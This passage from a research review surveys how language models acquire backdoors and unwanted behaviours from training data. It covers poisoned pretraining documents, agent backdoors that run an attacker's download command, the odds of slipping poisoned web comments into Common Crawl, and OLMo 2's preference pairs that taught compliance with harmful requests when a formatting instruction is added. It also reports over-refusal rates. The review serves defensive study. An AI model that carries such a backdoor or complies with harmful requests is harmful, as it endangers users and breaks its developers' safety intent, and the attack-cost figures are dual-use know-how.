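The success rate stays fixed as $n$ grows only if $0.86^k\ln n$ stays constant. Going from 1,000 to 100,000 examples multiplies $\ln n$ by 5/3, so $0.86^k$ must fall to 3/5 of its value. This hundredfold increase in data therefore requires only $\ln(5/3)/\ln(1/0.86) \approx 3.4$ more poisoned examples. Souly and colleagues warn that many other formulas would fit the same points, so this one can't be relied on for much larger data sets.

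In this experiment, each data set contained equal numbers of poisoned examples and harmful requests paired with refusals, and the rest was harmless instructions. The larger data sets differed only in having more harmless instructions. The result shows that adding unrelated data does not protect a model, but it leaves open whether adding more refusals would.

The researchers also fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo to switch to German. At data set sizes of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000, the backdoor's success rate passed 80% at between 50 and 90 poisoned examples. The learning rate, which sets how far the parameters move at each step, had a much larger effect than the amount of clean data. Raising it sixteenfold cut the number of poisoned examples needed from 90 to 20.

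The order of the fine-tuning data also mattered. Twenty poisoned examples had some lasting effect on Llama when they came at the start of fine-tuning, but none when they came after thousands of harmless ones. Souly and colleagues have no good explanation, but they suggest that the harmless examples move the model's parameters to values from which the planted behaviour is harder to learn.

A more complicated behaviour can take many more examples. Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026), in *SilentCall*, fine-tuned a model with 4 billion parameters 161 times to make it issue a hidden malicious command alongside the one the user had asked for. They counted the backdoor as installed if it worked on at least 90% of triggered requests. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples reached that rate, even when those examples made up nearly half the data, and success became common only from about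 1,000. The number of poisoned examples again predicted success better than their share of the data, but the number needed was roughly ten times what it took to make GPT-3.5 Turbo switch languages. Near the threshold, four runs on the same mixture that differed only in their random seeds had success rates ranging from 23% to 99.7%.

### Whether a backdoor survives post-training

Souly and colleagues did not put their 72 models through post-training, so they did not show that 250 documents can compromise a finished chatbot. They tested a simplified version of post-training on Pythia and GPT-3.5 Turbo. They treated German replies as the bad behaviour and fine-tuned the poisoned models to answer German questions in English. This brought the attack's success rate close to zero on Pythia, and 100 such examples cut it to below 30% on GPT-3.5 Turbo. But this training directly opposed the planted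 behaviour, and a developer who doesn't know what an attacker has planted would find it harder to choose the right examples.

The best earlier evidence came from Zhang and colleagues, who put their models through ordinary SFT and DPO. With 0.1% of the pretraining data poisoned, three of their four attacks still had a measurable effect afterwards. One made the model write gibberish after a trigger, on up to 100% of prompts. Another made it repeat its private instructions after a trigger, and the third made it favour a particular product or false fact for every user. The fourth attack, meant to undo refusals, did not persist. Its trigger often garbled the models' replies but did not make them measurably less safe.

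Backdoors planted after pretraining vary just as much in how well they survive later training. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026), poisoning 90 of 4,500 refusal examples (2%) produced a backdoor with a success rate above 90%, but DPO on clean data then deactivated it. *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026) tested two AI agents, models that carry out tasks by issuing commands. SFT on clean data lowered the backdoor's success rate from 100% to 40% in the agent with 7 billion parameters and to 49% in the one with 3 billion. After further reinforcement learning, the rates were 44% and 55%. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) found that clean data sometimes makes an unreliable backdoor reliable.

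### Agents that run an attacker's command

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) filled part of this gap in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* by taking models through a full training pipeline. They pretrained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned. They then used clean SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning to turn each model into an agent that operates a computer through typed commands. The planted behaviour was to run a fixed command that would download and execute an attacker's program.

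They compared two kinds of trigger. One was a string of rare characters, which an attacker would have to place somewhere the agent would read it. The other was a company's name in an ordinary file path, which could appear in a user's own request. For each test prompt, they sampled 32 responses and recorded how many contained the command and whether any did. The table gives results from the end of the pipeline, averaged over three training runs.

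| Parameters | File path: one response | File path: any of 32 | Rare string: one response | Rare string: any of 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 0.7% | 13.1% | 0.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 10.9% | 51.9% | 0.4% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 50.9% | 92.7% | 1.8% | 10.5% |

Post-training did almost nothing to remove the backdoor. For the file-path trigger in the largest model, the "any of 32" figure was 92.0% after SFT, 91.3% after DPO and 92.7% after reinforcement learning. Agents trained without poison never produced the command. Poisoned agents almost never produced it without the trigger, and they scored as well as clean agents on ordinary tasks, so normal testing would not have revealed the backdoor.

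These results required far more than 250 documents. Hu and colleagues' documents were about 200 tokens each, so 0.1% of the corpus was around 500,000 documents. With 250 documents, the success rate was 0.0% at all three sizes. The comparison with Souly and colleagues' gibberish experiment is not quite fair, because 250 of these documents contain only about 50,000 tokens, an eighth of the 420,000 in that experiment. But 2,500 of them contain about 500,000 tokens, and the final success rate was still between 0% and 1.4%, even counting a success in any of 32 responses.

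These runs don't show whether the small models never learned the rule or learned it and then lost it. The base models couldn't yet follow the chat format, so there was no good way to test them before SFT.

The results also don't show whether the number of poisoned documents or their share of the training data matters for this behaviour. Fifty thousand poisoned documents gave a final rate of 0.6% in the smallest model, 20.8% in the middle one and 0.8% in the largest, each from a single training run with the rare-string trigger. The middle model's 20.8% is also higher than the 4.0% that models of the same size averaged with about ten times as many poisoned documents. With 0.1% poison and the file-path trigger, three runs of the middle model that differed only in their random seeds ended between 24% and 84%. With so much variation, a single run is weak evidence of how many documents are needed.

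The content of the documents mattered most. Hu and colleagues wrote them in two styles, with the same trigger, command and number of tokens. In the largest model, one style led to the 92.7% in the table and the other to 3.2%. Better-written documents might therefore succeed where these 250 failed.

### Text from public web discussions

Needing only a few poisoned documents helps an attacker only if they can get those documents into the training data. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) estimated the odds of doing this through comments on public web pages. They took 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, a public web archive that many developers train on, and replaced existing comments with their own text, without posting anything on real sites. They then ran the pages through the filters used for Olmo 3.

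About 3.4% of the pages had comments. On those pages, the inserted text survived the conversion from web page to plain text 71.9% of the time, and 5.5% of the pages where it survived passed the quality filters. Multiplying the three rates gives a 0.13% chance that an attempt on a random page ends up in the training data. An attacker would therefore need to try about 190,000 pages to get 250 poisoned ones into the corpus, which Graf and colleagues consider feasible with automated posting.

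That estimate probably makes the attack look too easy. The comments it considered averaged 37.5 words, or about 50 tokens, while the documents that Souly and colleagues used averaged 1,680 tokens. If the amount of poisoned text matters as well as the number of documents, matching the 420,000 tokens in their 250 documents would take about 8,400 surviving comments and more than six million attempts. Some developers also have a language model rewrite web text before training on it, and Graf and colleagues found that this step removed gibberish attacks but preserved about two-thirds of false claims about products.

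They therefore tested a preference for one company over its rival, which natural-looking comments could teach. They pretrained models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on about 40 tokens per parameter, and poisoned 0.001%, 0.01% or 0.1% of the tokens. They then measured how often a model assigned a higher probability to a statement favouring the attacker's company than to the same statement with the names swapped.

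Graf and colleagues set the poison as a share of the training data, but their results fit the idea that the absolute amount matters more. At 0.01%, the 65-million-parameter model was trained on about 260,000 poisoned tokens, and its preference shifted by 9.5 percentage points. At 0.001%, the 709-million-parameter model was trained on about 280,000, and its preference shifted by 11.1 points. At 0.1% and 0.01% respectively, the same two models were trained on 2.6 million and 2.8 million poisoned tokens, and their preferences shifted by 18.6 and 17.6 points. In both comparisons, the share differs tenfold but the effect is nearly the same. This extends the pattern to a behaviour with no trigger, though the larger model might also have learned more from each example.

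SFT on clean data then removed most of the effect, and more of it in the larger models. These are the shifts with 0.1% of the tokens poisoned, in percentage points relative to a clean model of the same size:

| Parameters | After pretraining | After SFT | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 18.6 | 7.4 | 40% |
| 150 million | 20.1 | 5.6 | 28% |
| 260 million | 19.6 | 4.9 | 25% |
| 709 million | 20.7 | 0.9 | 4% |
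| 1.3 billion | 19.0 | 2.6 | 14% |

The test used only 20 held-out items for each of three pairs of companies, so the difference between the last two rows may be noise. The overall decline is too large to dismiss as noise.

### Larger models

Hu and colleagues found the opposite trend, with the backdoor stronger in larger agents at the end of training. The results may differ because the studies tested different behaviours. A preference between two companies affects ordinary answers, so SFT on ordinary chats can push it back towards neutral even if no chat mentions the companies. A command tied to a trigger doesn't affect ordinary answers, so clean training puts little pressure on the model to unlearn it. But the two studies also used different data, model sizes and measures, and nobody has run both behaviours through the same pipeline. Zhang and colleagues found that larger models were more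 vulnerable to the attack that leaks private instructions, but saw no clear pattern for the other attacks.

All of these models are much smaller than the leading commercial ones. 250 documents of the kind Souly and colleagues used would make up about 0.000007% of a corpus as large as Olmo 3's. That is one twenty-third of the smallest share with which their attack succeeded, and Anthropic says it is unclear how far the trend continues. Zhang and colleagues suggest that developers test this directly by including a few harmless backdoors in their own large pretraining runs, at several doses, and checking which ones still work at the end of post-training.

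## Preference pairs that taught OLMo 2 to comply with harmful requests

Training data can weaken a safety behaviour even when no attacker is involved. One example is the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2, from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), which preceded the institute's Olmo 3. After SFT, the model refused to write a message spreading false information about a competitor, whether or not the request ended with a 50-word limit. After DPO on 378,341 preference pairs, it still refused the plain request but complied with the word-limited version in 95 of 100 attempts.

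Xiao and Aranguri (2026), in *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, call this "distractor-triggered compliance", where the distractor is a harmless instruction about length, tone or format. They took 120 harmful requests with such instructions from a public collection of real chatbot conversations, sampled 100 responses to each, and had GPT-5-mini rate how harmful the responses were. The SFT model almost never gave a harmful response. The DPO model gave one 7.63% of the time, and the 32-billion-parameter version about 25% of the time.

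Ai2's own safety tests barely detected the change. In *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), the technical report on these models, the 7-billion-parameter model's safety score falls from 94.6 after SFT to 93.7 after DPO, while its average over all tests rises from 51.4 to 55.9. Xiao and Aranguri point out that standard safety tests don't add harmless formatting instructions to harmful requests.

### How automated grading came to prefer compliance

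Ai2 built the preference pairs with a method from *Tulu 3* (2024), its earlier post-training project. Several language models answer each prompt, and GPT-4o rates every response for helpfulness, instruction-following, honesty and truthfulness. The response with the highest average rating becomes the preferred one, and another picked at random becomes the rejected one. For OLMo 2, the responses came from a pool of 20 models.

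None of the four ratings measures safety. Suppose one model writes the false message about a competitor and scores 5 for helpfulness and instruction-following but 2 for honesty and truthfulness, an average of 3.5. A refusal that scores 1 for the first two and 5 for the last two averages 3, so the harmful response is labelled as preferred and DPO trains OLMo 2 to favour it.

Formatting instructions may have become the trigger because the preference data contained many of them. In the mix for the 8-billion-parameter Tulu 3 model, about 96,000 of the 271,409 pairs came from sets built around explicit constraints. The grader has a concrete reason to reward a response that meets the constraint. Xiao and Aranguri did not test this explanation by retraining without those sets.

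In one pair that Xiao and Aranguri found, a user asks for a medieval British insult aimed at someone called Tobi. The preferred response supplies the insult and the rejected one refuses. *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, a later web version of the study from Goodfire, the interpretability company where Aranguri works, summarises the five pairs that their method ranked highest. These pairs include explicit comic stories and a poem mocking a public figure's appearance. Xiao and Aranguri call such pairs mislabelled, but many people would see nothing wrong with writing the poem.

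Other pairs favour refusal. In one, the preferred response refuses to write a sarcastic critique of a children's television show. So the grading was inconsistent about refusals, and nobody had chosen which pairs would favour compliance, unlike in the label-flipping attacks on preference data.

One remedy is to grade safety prompts on a separate scale. *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) describes a grading model that used a five-point safety scale for one data set of safety instructions and a helpfulness scale for most of the others. This only helps if the developer knows which prompts need the safety scale, and a prompt that needs it, such as a request for a comic story, could easily be in an ordinary data set.

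### Tracing the behaviour to individual pairs

Xiao and Aranguri's method compares *activations*, the lists of numbers that a network computes at each layer as it processes text. It relies on the observation that many behaviours correspond roughly to a direction in the space of activations.

To collect examples of the changed behaviour, they first had the language model Grok write 8,000 harmful requests, then sampled responses from the SFT and DPO models with and without a distractor. They kept the 150 requests for which only the DPO model with the distractor produced anything harmful.

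For each of these prompts $p$, let $r_1$ be the DPO model's harmful response and $r_0$ the SFT model's harmless one. They fed both responses to the SFT model and averaged its activations over the words of each response. If $a(p,r)$ is that average, the change in behaviour is

$$v=a(p,r_1)-a(p,r_0).$$

Averaging $v$ over the 150 prompts gives a single vector, $v_{\text{behaviour}}$. As a check, they added a multiple of this vector to the SFT model's activations while it answered. The rate of harmful responses to requests with a distractor rose from 0% to 29%, while responses to plain harmful requests hardly changed.

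Each preference pair gets a vector in the same way. For a pair $d$ with prompt $p_d$, preferred response $r_d^+$ and rejected response $r_d^-$, it is

$$v_d=a(p_d,r_d^+)-a(p_d,r_d^-).$$

The pair's score is the cosine similarity between the two vectors:

$$\text{score}(d)=\frac{v_{\text{behaviour}}\cdot v_d}{\|v_{\text{behaviour}}\|\,\|v_d\|}.$$

A score of 1 means the two vectors point the same way, 0 means they are perpendicular, and −1 means they point in opposite directions. The scores ran from −0.63 to 0.59. Switching a pair's preferred and rejected responses changes the sign of $v_d$, so a pair that scored 0.59 then scores −0.59.

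Unlike an influence function, the score doesn't estimate how much removing the pair would change the model. It also doesn't account for overlap between near-duplicates. To test whether the top-ranked pairs mattered, Xiao and Aranguri deleted them or switched their labels, then reran DPO from the SFT checkpoint.

They compared this ranking with two others. The gradient-based method, LESS, ranks pairs by how closely their gradients resemble those of the 150 harmful examples. The other ranking used GPT-5-mini's toxicity ratings of both responses in every pair, and put first the pairs whose preferred response was rated most toxic relative to the rejected one.

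All three rankings require someone to have already noticed the problem. Xiao and Aranguri also clustered random pairs and user prompts by the similarity of their vectors, which revealed heavier use of bold text, longer replies to greetings, and more compliance with harmful requests. But Goodfire says they first noticed the distractor pattern in the user prompts themselves, and does not claim that clustering alone would have found it.

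### Deleting or switching 30,000 pairs

The table gives the percentage of harmful responses after retraining, with the reported 95% confidence intervals. The rate with the original data was 7.63 ± 0.36%.

| Ranking | Delete 3,000 | Delete 12,000 | Delete 30,000 | Switch 3,000 | Switch 12,000 | Switch 30,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activations | 5.13 ± 0.31 | 3.30 ± 0.26 | 2.86 ± 0.23 | 6.38 ± 0.36 | 6.33 ± 0.34 | 1.66 ± 0.19 |
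| Gradients | 3.75 ± 0.33 | 3.10 ± 0.31 | 5.78 ± 0.41 | 6.71 ± 0.41 | 2.57 ± 0.28 | 2.51 ± 0.28 |
| Language-model judge | 3.48 ± 0.35 | 3.90 ± 0.35 | 3.61 ± 0.31 | 6.89 ± 0.47 | 4.63 ± 0.39 | 3.73 ± 0.34 |
| Random | 6.78 ± 0.46 | 8.18 ± 0.49 | 6.67 ± 0.45 | 7.68 ± 0.45 | 5.16 ± 0.39 | 4.96 ± 0.33 |

The activation ranking gave the best results at 30,000 pairs, or 7.9% of the data. Deleting those pairs cut harmful responses by 63%, and switching their labels cut them by 78%. At 3,000 pairs, however, deletion worked better with either of the other two rankings.

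The gradient ranking did worse with 30,000 deletions than with 12,000. Xiao and Aranguri suggest that gradients become noisy further down the ranking, whereas similarity of activations still reflects what the pairs are about. Differences between training runs could also explain part of the decline, since the confidence intervals account only for the choice of test prompts, and random deletion gave results from 6.67% to 8.18%.

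The intervals also look too narrow. With 12,000 responses and a true rate of 7.63%, chance alone gives an interval of about ±0.48 percentage points, and differences between prompts should widen it. Gaps of about one percentage point are therefore weak evidence that the methods differ.

Switching 30,000 labels at random also lowered the rate, to 4.96%. That reduction was almost half as large as the one from switching the same number chosen by the activation ranking. Some of the benefit therefore probably comes from weakening DPO in general rather than from correcting particular pairs.

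Switching 3,000 pairs did less than deleting them under all three targeted rankings, whereas in the vote example relabelling always did more than deletion. Xiao and Aranguri suggest that correct labels must reach some minimum number to outweigh the remaining bad ones. They did not test this explanation further, and it doesn't account for why deleting the same bad labels worked better.

Deleting the 30,000 pairs did not reduce the model's general ability. On GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, it scored 72.9% after deletion, against 72.5% with the original data. Switching the pairs instead lowered the score to 68.2%, about the same as after random switching. Neither deleting nor switching the pairs lowered scores for following instructions.

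Unnecessary refusals rose slightly after both interventions. On XSTest, which contains harmless questions that sound dangerous, the SFT model had refused 14.4% and the DPO model 6.8%. The rate was 9.2% after deletion and 11.2% after switching, though with standard errors of nearly two points, the increase after deletion may be noise. DPO had made the model more willing to answer both harmful questions and harmless ones that sound dangerous, and the interventions may have undone some of the useful change along with the harmful one.

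Ranking all the pairs cost about $30 in computing with activations, $320 with gradients and $500 with the judge. These figures exclude the search for the 150 examples that both the activation and gradient rankings need. As described, that search involved 3.2 million responses: 8,000 requests, two models, two versions of each request and 100 samples. Rating the whole preference set with the judge involves only about 757,000 responses.

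Xiao and Aranguri also tried a larger deletion, removing every pair that contained a response from any of four source models. These were the models whose preferred responses were most overrepresented among the top 3,000 pairs. The best version used a variant of the activation ranking that scores each pair by its closest match among the 150 examples. It lowered the harmful rate to 1.17 ± 0.19% without hurting the mathematics score. But fewer than 2% of those models' preferred responses were in the top 3,000, so most of the deleted pairs had not been flagged. A comparison with four randomly chosen source models would have shown how much the choice of models mattered.

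### Why 30,000 is not the removal count

The number of pairs to delete depends on what counts as reversing the behaviour. The next table gives the smallest intervention in the study that brought the harmful rate below each of several targets.

| Target for harmful responses | Pairs deleted | Pairs switched |
|---|---|---|
| Below 3.8%, half the original rate | 3,000 | 12,000 |
| Below 3% | 30,000 | 12,000 |
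| Below 2% | At least 92,622 | 30,000 |
| Near zero, as after SFT | 378,341 | Not reached |

The figure of 92,622 is the number of preferred responses from the four source models in the best large deletion. More pairs than that were deleted, because some other pairs had a rejected response from one of those models. The last deletion figure is trivial because removing every preference pair means there is no DPO, so the result is just the SFT model.

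These numbers are only upper bounds, because Xiao and Aranguri tried just three sizes for their ranked deletions, and 500 well-chosen pairs might also have halved the rate. The ranking also matters. When they had the judge consider instruction-following as well as toxicity, deleting 3,000 pairs lowered the rate to 3.17%, nearly as far as deleting 30,000 with the activation ranking.

Nobody has a certificate for this kind of training, so there is no useful lower bound. The experiments also stopped after DPO and did not include the reinforcement learning that the released model went through.

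### Thirty examples from a smaller data set

In *DATE-LM*, Jiao, Pan and colleagues (2025) ran a similar test with known unsafe examples. They fine-tuned three models on 10,000 harmless conversations mixed with 66 to 97 unsafe ones. They used LESS to pick the 30 examples most responsible for unsafe behaviour, deleted them and fine-tuned again. GPT-4o rated the responses from 1 to 5, and the unsafe rate is the share that received a 5.

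The table gives the results for the largest model, Llama-3.1-8B, with each of three sources of unsafe examples.

| Source | Unsafe examples | Unsafe rate, all data | Top 30 deleted | All unsafe examples deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToxicChat | 97 | 40.7% | 22.7% | 32.0% |
| XSTest-response | 66 | 86.0% | 72.0% | 62.0% |
| JailbreakBench | 70 | 60.0% | 55.3% | 56.0% |

The unsafe rate fell in eight of the nine combinations of model and source. These deletions covered only 0.3% of the training data, but the unsafe examples were much easier to find than in OLMo 2's data. They were clearly different from the rest, and 30 deletions could remove up to 45% of them. Nobody knows how many of OLMo 2's 378,341 pairs wrongly favour compliance.

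The results in the table are also noisy. In two rows, deleting 30 examples lowered the rate further than deleting every unsafe example. A different ranking, based on similarity of activations, separated the JailbreakBench examples from the harmless data almost perfectly, yet the rate rose from 60% to 74% after its top 30 examples were deleted. Jiao and colleagues averaged over five rounds of sampling responses, which doesn't account for variation between fine-tuning runs.

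Jiao and colleagues added refusals of unsafe requests to the data, which made the unsafe examples harder to find. They scored each ranking from 0 to 1, where 1 means that every unsafe example ranked above every other example. For the 8-billion-parameter model, the average score fell from 0.63 to 0.37 for LESS and from 0.99 to 0.59 for activation similarity. The score for Wildguard, a classifier trained to recognise unsafe content, stayed at about 0.82.

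A refusal and a harmful reply to the same request have a lot in common, so similarity is a poor way to tell them apart. Preference pairs make this easier, because subtracting the rejected response's activations from the preferred one's removes much of what the two share, and the sign of the score shows which was preferred. This may be why the lowest-ranked OLMo 2 pairs favoured refusal.

### The same problem in Olmo 3

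Newer preference data had similar faults. Xiao and Aranguri applied their clustering to Olmo 3 7B and found a group of harmful role-play prompts. The SFT model gave harmful responses to these prompts 39.3% of the time, while the DPO model did so 70.0% of the time.

In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) found that all four models they studied, which had 7 to 70 billion parameters, complied with harmful requests more often after DPO. Most of these runs used Dolci, Olmo 3's preference data. Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging* describes a Dolci pair in which the prompt casts the model as a rogue AI in a fictional world and asks it to find a dealer. The preferred response plays along and the rejected one refuses. Ai2 (2026) has since described the problem publicly and attributes part of the increase in compliance to pairs like this.

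Bhalla and colleagues compared deleting the suspect pairs with changing the reward that DPO assigns to each response. The new reward is $r-\lambda s$, where $r$ is the original reward, $s$ measures how strongly the response shows an unwanted feature, and $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty. Changing the reward was the only method that fairly consistently increased refusals of harmful requests without also increasing refusals of harmless ones. Deletion can only remove what the model would learn from the suspect pairs, whereas a larger $\lambda$ can push the model further towards refusal than the data would.

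Deleting preference pairs can also fail to prevent a behaviour because the model learned it at an earlier stage of training. Bhalla and colleagues removed preference pairs that encouraged one kind of objectionable fan fiction, but DPO still made the model somewhat more willing to write it. They then found a much larger group of similar examples in the SFT data, which a count of removed preference pairs would not include.

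Refusals may be unusually easy to trace to particular training examples. In *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, Rosser and Lee fine-tuned an Olmo 3 base model on about 25,000 SFT examples and tried to remove seven behaviours, such as using bold text and telling users that their feelings are valid. Deleting the top-ranked 10% or 25% of examples worked better than deleting the same number at random for refusals, but seldom for the other behaviours. Training on coding problems alone increased the other behaviours to some degree but did not increase refusals, which suggests that refusals depend on more specific examples.

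## Deleting versus rewriting influential fine-tuning examples

Researchers first used influence functions to reverse predictions in models simple enough for the estimates to be reliable. In 2023, Yang and colleagues studied text classifiers built with logistic regression and a penalty on large parameters, across five tasks with 6,920 to 18,000 training texts each. With word counts as the input, the improved search found sets averaging 134 to 415 examples, or about 1% to 4% of the training data. Deleting those sets and retraining flipped 11% to 91% of test predictions, depending on the task.

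In *Relabel Minimal Training Subset to Flip a Prediction*, Yang and Yu (2023) ran the same kind of search for examples to relabel. The table compares the two studies' results on the tasks they share, with word counts and the simpler search. All figures are shares of the test texts.

| Task | Found a set to delete | Flipped after deletion | Found a set to relabel | Flipped after relabelling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
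| Movie reviews | 78% | 78% | 100% | 72% |
| Student essays | 12% | 12% | 77% | 40% |
| Hate speech | 67% | 65% | 99% | 87% |
| Tweets | 99% | 98% | 100% | 75% |

The search proposed a set to relabel for many more test texts than it did a set to delete, but the relabelled sets failed more often on retraining. This is probably because the estimates err in opposite directions, though neither study tested that explanation. Deleting examples leaves less data to counteract the change, so the true effect tends to exceed the estimate, as it did for the votes. Relabelling lowers a logistic regression's confidence in its predictions, which increases the curvature of its loss, so the parameters move less than estimated.

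Yang and Yu also found that a classifier's accuracy is a poor guide to how many training labels must change to flip one of its predictions. They trained a classifier on chest X-rays after flipping 10% of the training labels. Accuracy fell only from 85% to 84%, but the average number of further labels needed to flip a test prediction fell from 444 to 82. With 30% of the labels flipped, accuracy was still 79%, but the average was down to 19.

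### The same 1,600 examples, changed in four ways

Fine-tuning a language model is a much harder case. In *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four open-weight base models, with 1 to 7 billion parameters, on the same 64,000 SFT examples in the same order. They studied *abstention*, which means declining to answer a question that has no known answer or rests on a false premise. One of their questions is how long it will be before artificial intelligence takes over the world.

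They paired 300 such questions with short abstentions and used the average log-probability of those abstentions as the quantity $f$ in the influence function. This gave every SFT example a score. The 1,600 highest-scoring examples, 2.5% of the data, supposedly made the model more likely to abstain, and the 1,600 lowest-scoring examples made it less likely to.

Luo and colleagues then retrained each model after making one of four changes to one of these sets:

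- deleting the examples;
- doubling their weight in the training loss;
- replacing each response with an abstention, drawn from 80 templates;
- replacing each response with a statement of compliance, drawn from 20 templates, such as "Absolutely, I am fully ready to comply with your request."

They made the same changes to random sets of 1,600.

Deleting the selected examples and doubling their weight both had unstable effects on how often the model abstained. The scores predicted that the model would abstain less after the top-ranked examples were deleted and more after their weight was doubled, with the opposite effects for the bottom-ranked examples. Both changes often failed to beat random selection and sometimes changed abstention in the opposite direction from the prediction. Other weights didn't help, and neither did using 800 or 3,200 examples.

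Rewriting worked in both directions, and its effect generally grew with the number of examples rewritten. The next table shows the share of unanswerable questions on which each model abstained after the responses were rewritten as abstentions.

| Model | Original data | Random set rewritten | Top-ranked set rewritten | Bottom-ranked set rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-1B | 35.4% | 38.5% | 43.0% | 49.0% |
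| Qwen3.5-2B | 47.5% | 47.6% | 56.1% | 63.2% |
| Gemma3-4B | 42.0% | 47.5% | 62.8% | 49.3% |
| OLMo2-7B | 46.9% | 50.2% | 59.7% | 63.3% |

The better of the two ranked sets beat random selection by 10 to 16 percentage points in every model. The worse set beat random selection by 4 to 10 points in three models, but by only 2 points in Gemma, a difference that may be noise.

The models also abstained more often when they should have answered. Rewriting the bottom-ranked set lowered the share of OLMo2-7B's abstentions that were justified from 77% to 68%. Still, the models had not simply learned to refuse everything. The gains were largest on the two kinds of question used to compute the scores. On questions that left out necessary context, the ranked sets often did worse than random ones.

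### Refusing harmful requests

Luo and colleagues repeated the experiment on OLMo2-7B, using refusals of harmful requests instead of abstentions. The table shows the model's safety score on HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, where higher is safer. The model scored 84.1 when trained on the original data.

| Change to 1,600 examples | Top-ranked set | Bottom-ranked set | Random set |
|---|---|---|---|
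| Delete | 82.5 | 82.5 | 80.6 |
| Double the weight | 81.6 | 86.3 | 85.3 |
| Rewrite as refusals | 85.9 | 83.8 | 84.4 |
| Rewrite as compliance | 41.6 | 58.4 | 63.1 |

Deleting the examples that supposedly taught refusal lowered the score slightly less than deleting random ones, but rewriting the same examples as compliance halved it. If a score below 50 counts as reversing the behaviour, the alteration count for this model is at most 1,600, or 2.5% of the fine-tuning data. No smaller set was tried on this behaviour, so the true count could be far lower.

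Choosing the examples by influence mattered less here than it appears from the table. On WildJailbreak, where harmful requests are disguised, rewriting the responses in the top-ranked set to comply lowered the score from 79.2 to 33.4, but doing the same to a random set lowered it to 34.6. Most of the drop must therefore come from the new responses, regardless of which prompts they are attached to. The compliance templates also contain only a promise to answer, so some of the drop may come from replies that agree to help but contain nothing dangerous.

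Selecting examples by influence did help strengthen refusals. Rewriting the top-ranked set as refusals raised the WildJailbreak score to 88.0, compared with 79.5 for a random set. But it also lowered the XSTest score from 51.6 to 25.2, which Luo and colleagues attribute to the model refusing harmless requests. That can't fully explain the drop, because the score fell just as far when they rewrote the same set as compliance.

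### Why rewriting might do more than deletion

One explanation is that deleting an example removes a signal that other examples also provide, whereas rewriting it adds a signal that opposes them. Relabelling added an opposing signal of this kind in the kernel model with five similar examples.

Luo and colleagues tested this explanation's claim about opposing signals. They recomputed each selected example's influence on a finished model after replacing its original response with an abstention. The scores rose sharply, and those of the bottom-ranked examples changed sign, so these examples now pushed the model towards abstention. A second estimator, which doesn't use the Hessian, also gave the rewritten responses higher scores throughout training.

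They also tested whether choosing examples by topic was enough. They trained a probe to detect unanswerable questions from a model's activations, then rewrote the highest-scoring examples as abstentions. This had little effect, probably because many of those examples already contained abstentions. The influence ranking had found examples on a related topic whose responses could be changed more.

They did not test whether duplication is what makes deletion weak. A direct test would delete the selected examples together with everything similar to them. Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues did something close to this in *MathaMAGICal* (2026), with a small language model learning arithmetic from four kinds of training text. One kind was worked examples. Some of these pushed the model strongly towards the right answers and others just as strongly away, so their average influence was near zero. With all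 the worked examples deleted, the model solved none of 200 test problems, compared with 148 when the same amount of text was deleted at random. This supports the idea that a group can be essential when no single member is. But only the worked examples had the same format as the test, so the model may have lost the format as well as the arithmetic.

Another possible explanation is that the influence scores were right about which examples were relevant but wrong about the direction of their effect. Examples at both ends of the ranking were more related to unanswerable questions than the rest of the data, and rewriting either end as abstentions increased abstention. If the signs of the scores are unreliable, each set mixes helpful and harmful examples, and deleting it would have little net effect even if the data had no duplicates.

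Rewriting examples is not always more effective than deleting them. In OLMo 2, switching the labels of 3,000 preference pairs had less effect than deleting the pairs. There is little evidence for other SFT behaviours. A reader of Rosser and Lee's post on data filtering reported that removing bold text from the right responses reduced a model's use of bold, but could not reproduce the post's starting figures.

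### Why influence estimates fail in deep networks

The influence function assumes that the loss has a single optimum, that training has reached it, that the Hessian is exact and that one example's weight changes by a tiny amount. Fine-tuning a language model violates all of these assumptions.

An overparameterised network can fit its training data equally well with many sets of parameters, and the set it reaches depends on its initial parameters. The influence function describes a small change to the trained model's parameters, but retraining from scratch may produce very different ones. Developers also usually stop training before the loss reaches a minimum, so if they train the model further without the example, part of any difference comes from the extra steps rather than the example's removal.

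The third problem is that researchers approximate the curvature. They replace the Hessian with an approximation such as EK-FAC, which treats each layer separately and breaks its curvature into small factors that are easy to invert. They also add damping, which acts like a penalty on moving far from the finished model. Finally, deleting 1,600 examples is not a tiny change. In *Rescaled Influence Functions*, Rubinstein and Hopkins found that influence functions tend to underestimate the effect of deletions even in logistic regression, once there are about as many parameters as examples.

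In *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022) measured how much each problem contributes to the gap. They trained a range of small networks, deleted one random example at a time, and corrected the mismatches one by one. The different starting point, the damping and the unfinished training accounted for most of the gap. For most networks, treating the change as tiny and approximating the inverse each contributed at most a tenth as much. But this result is for single deletions, and the error from treating the change as tiny rose sharply as they removed more examples.

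They also identified what the estimates do approximate, which they call the *proximal Bregman response function* (PBRF). If the finished model has parameters $\theta^s$ and we want to remove example $z$, the PBRF is the $\theta$ that minimises

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_i D_i(\theta,\theta^s)-\frac{1}{n}L(z,\theta)+\frac{\lambda}{2}\|\theta-\theta^s\|^2.$$

The first term measures how far the new model's outputs on the training examples are from the finished model's. The second rewards a higher loss on $z$, and the third keeps the parameters close to where they were, with $\lambda$ as the damping. The PBRF is therefore the result of making the finished model forget one example while changing as little else as possible. Retraining without the example differs because the new model never learns from that example, and nothing keeps the new model close to the finished one.

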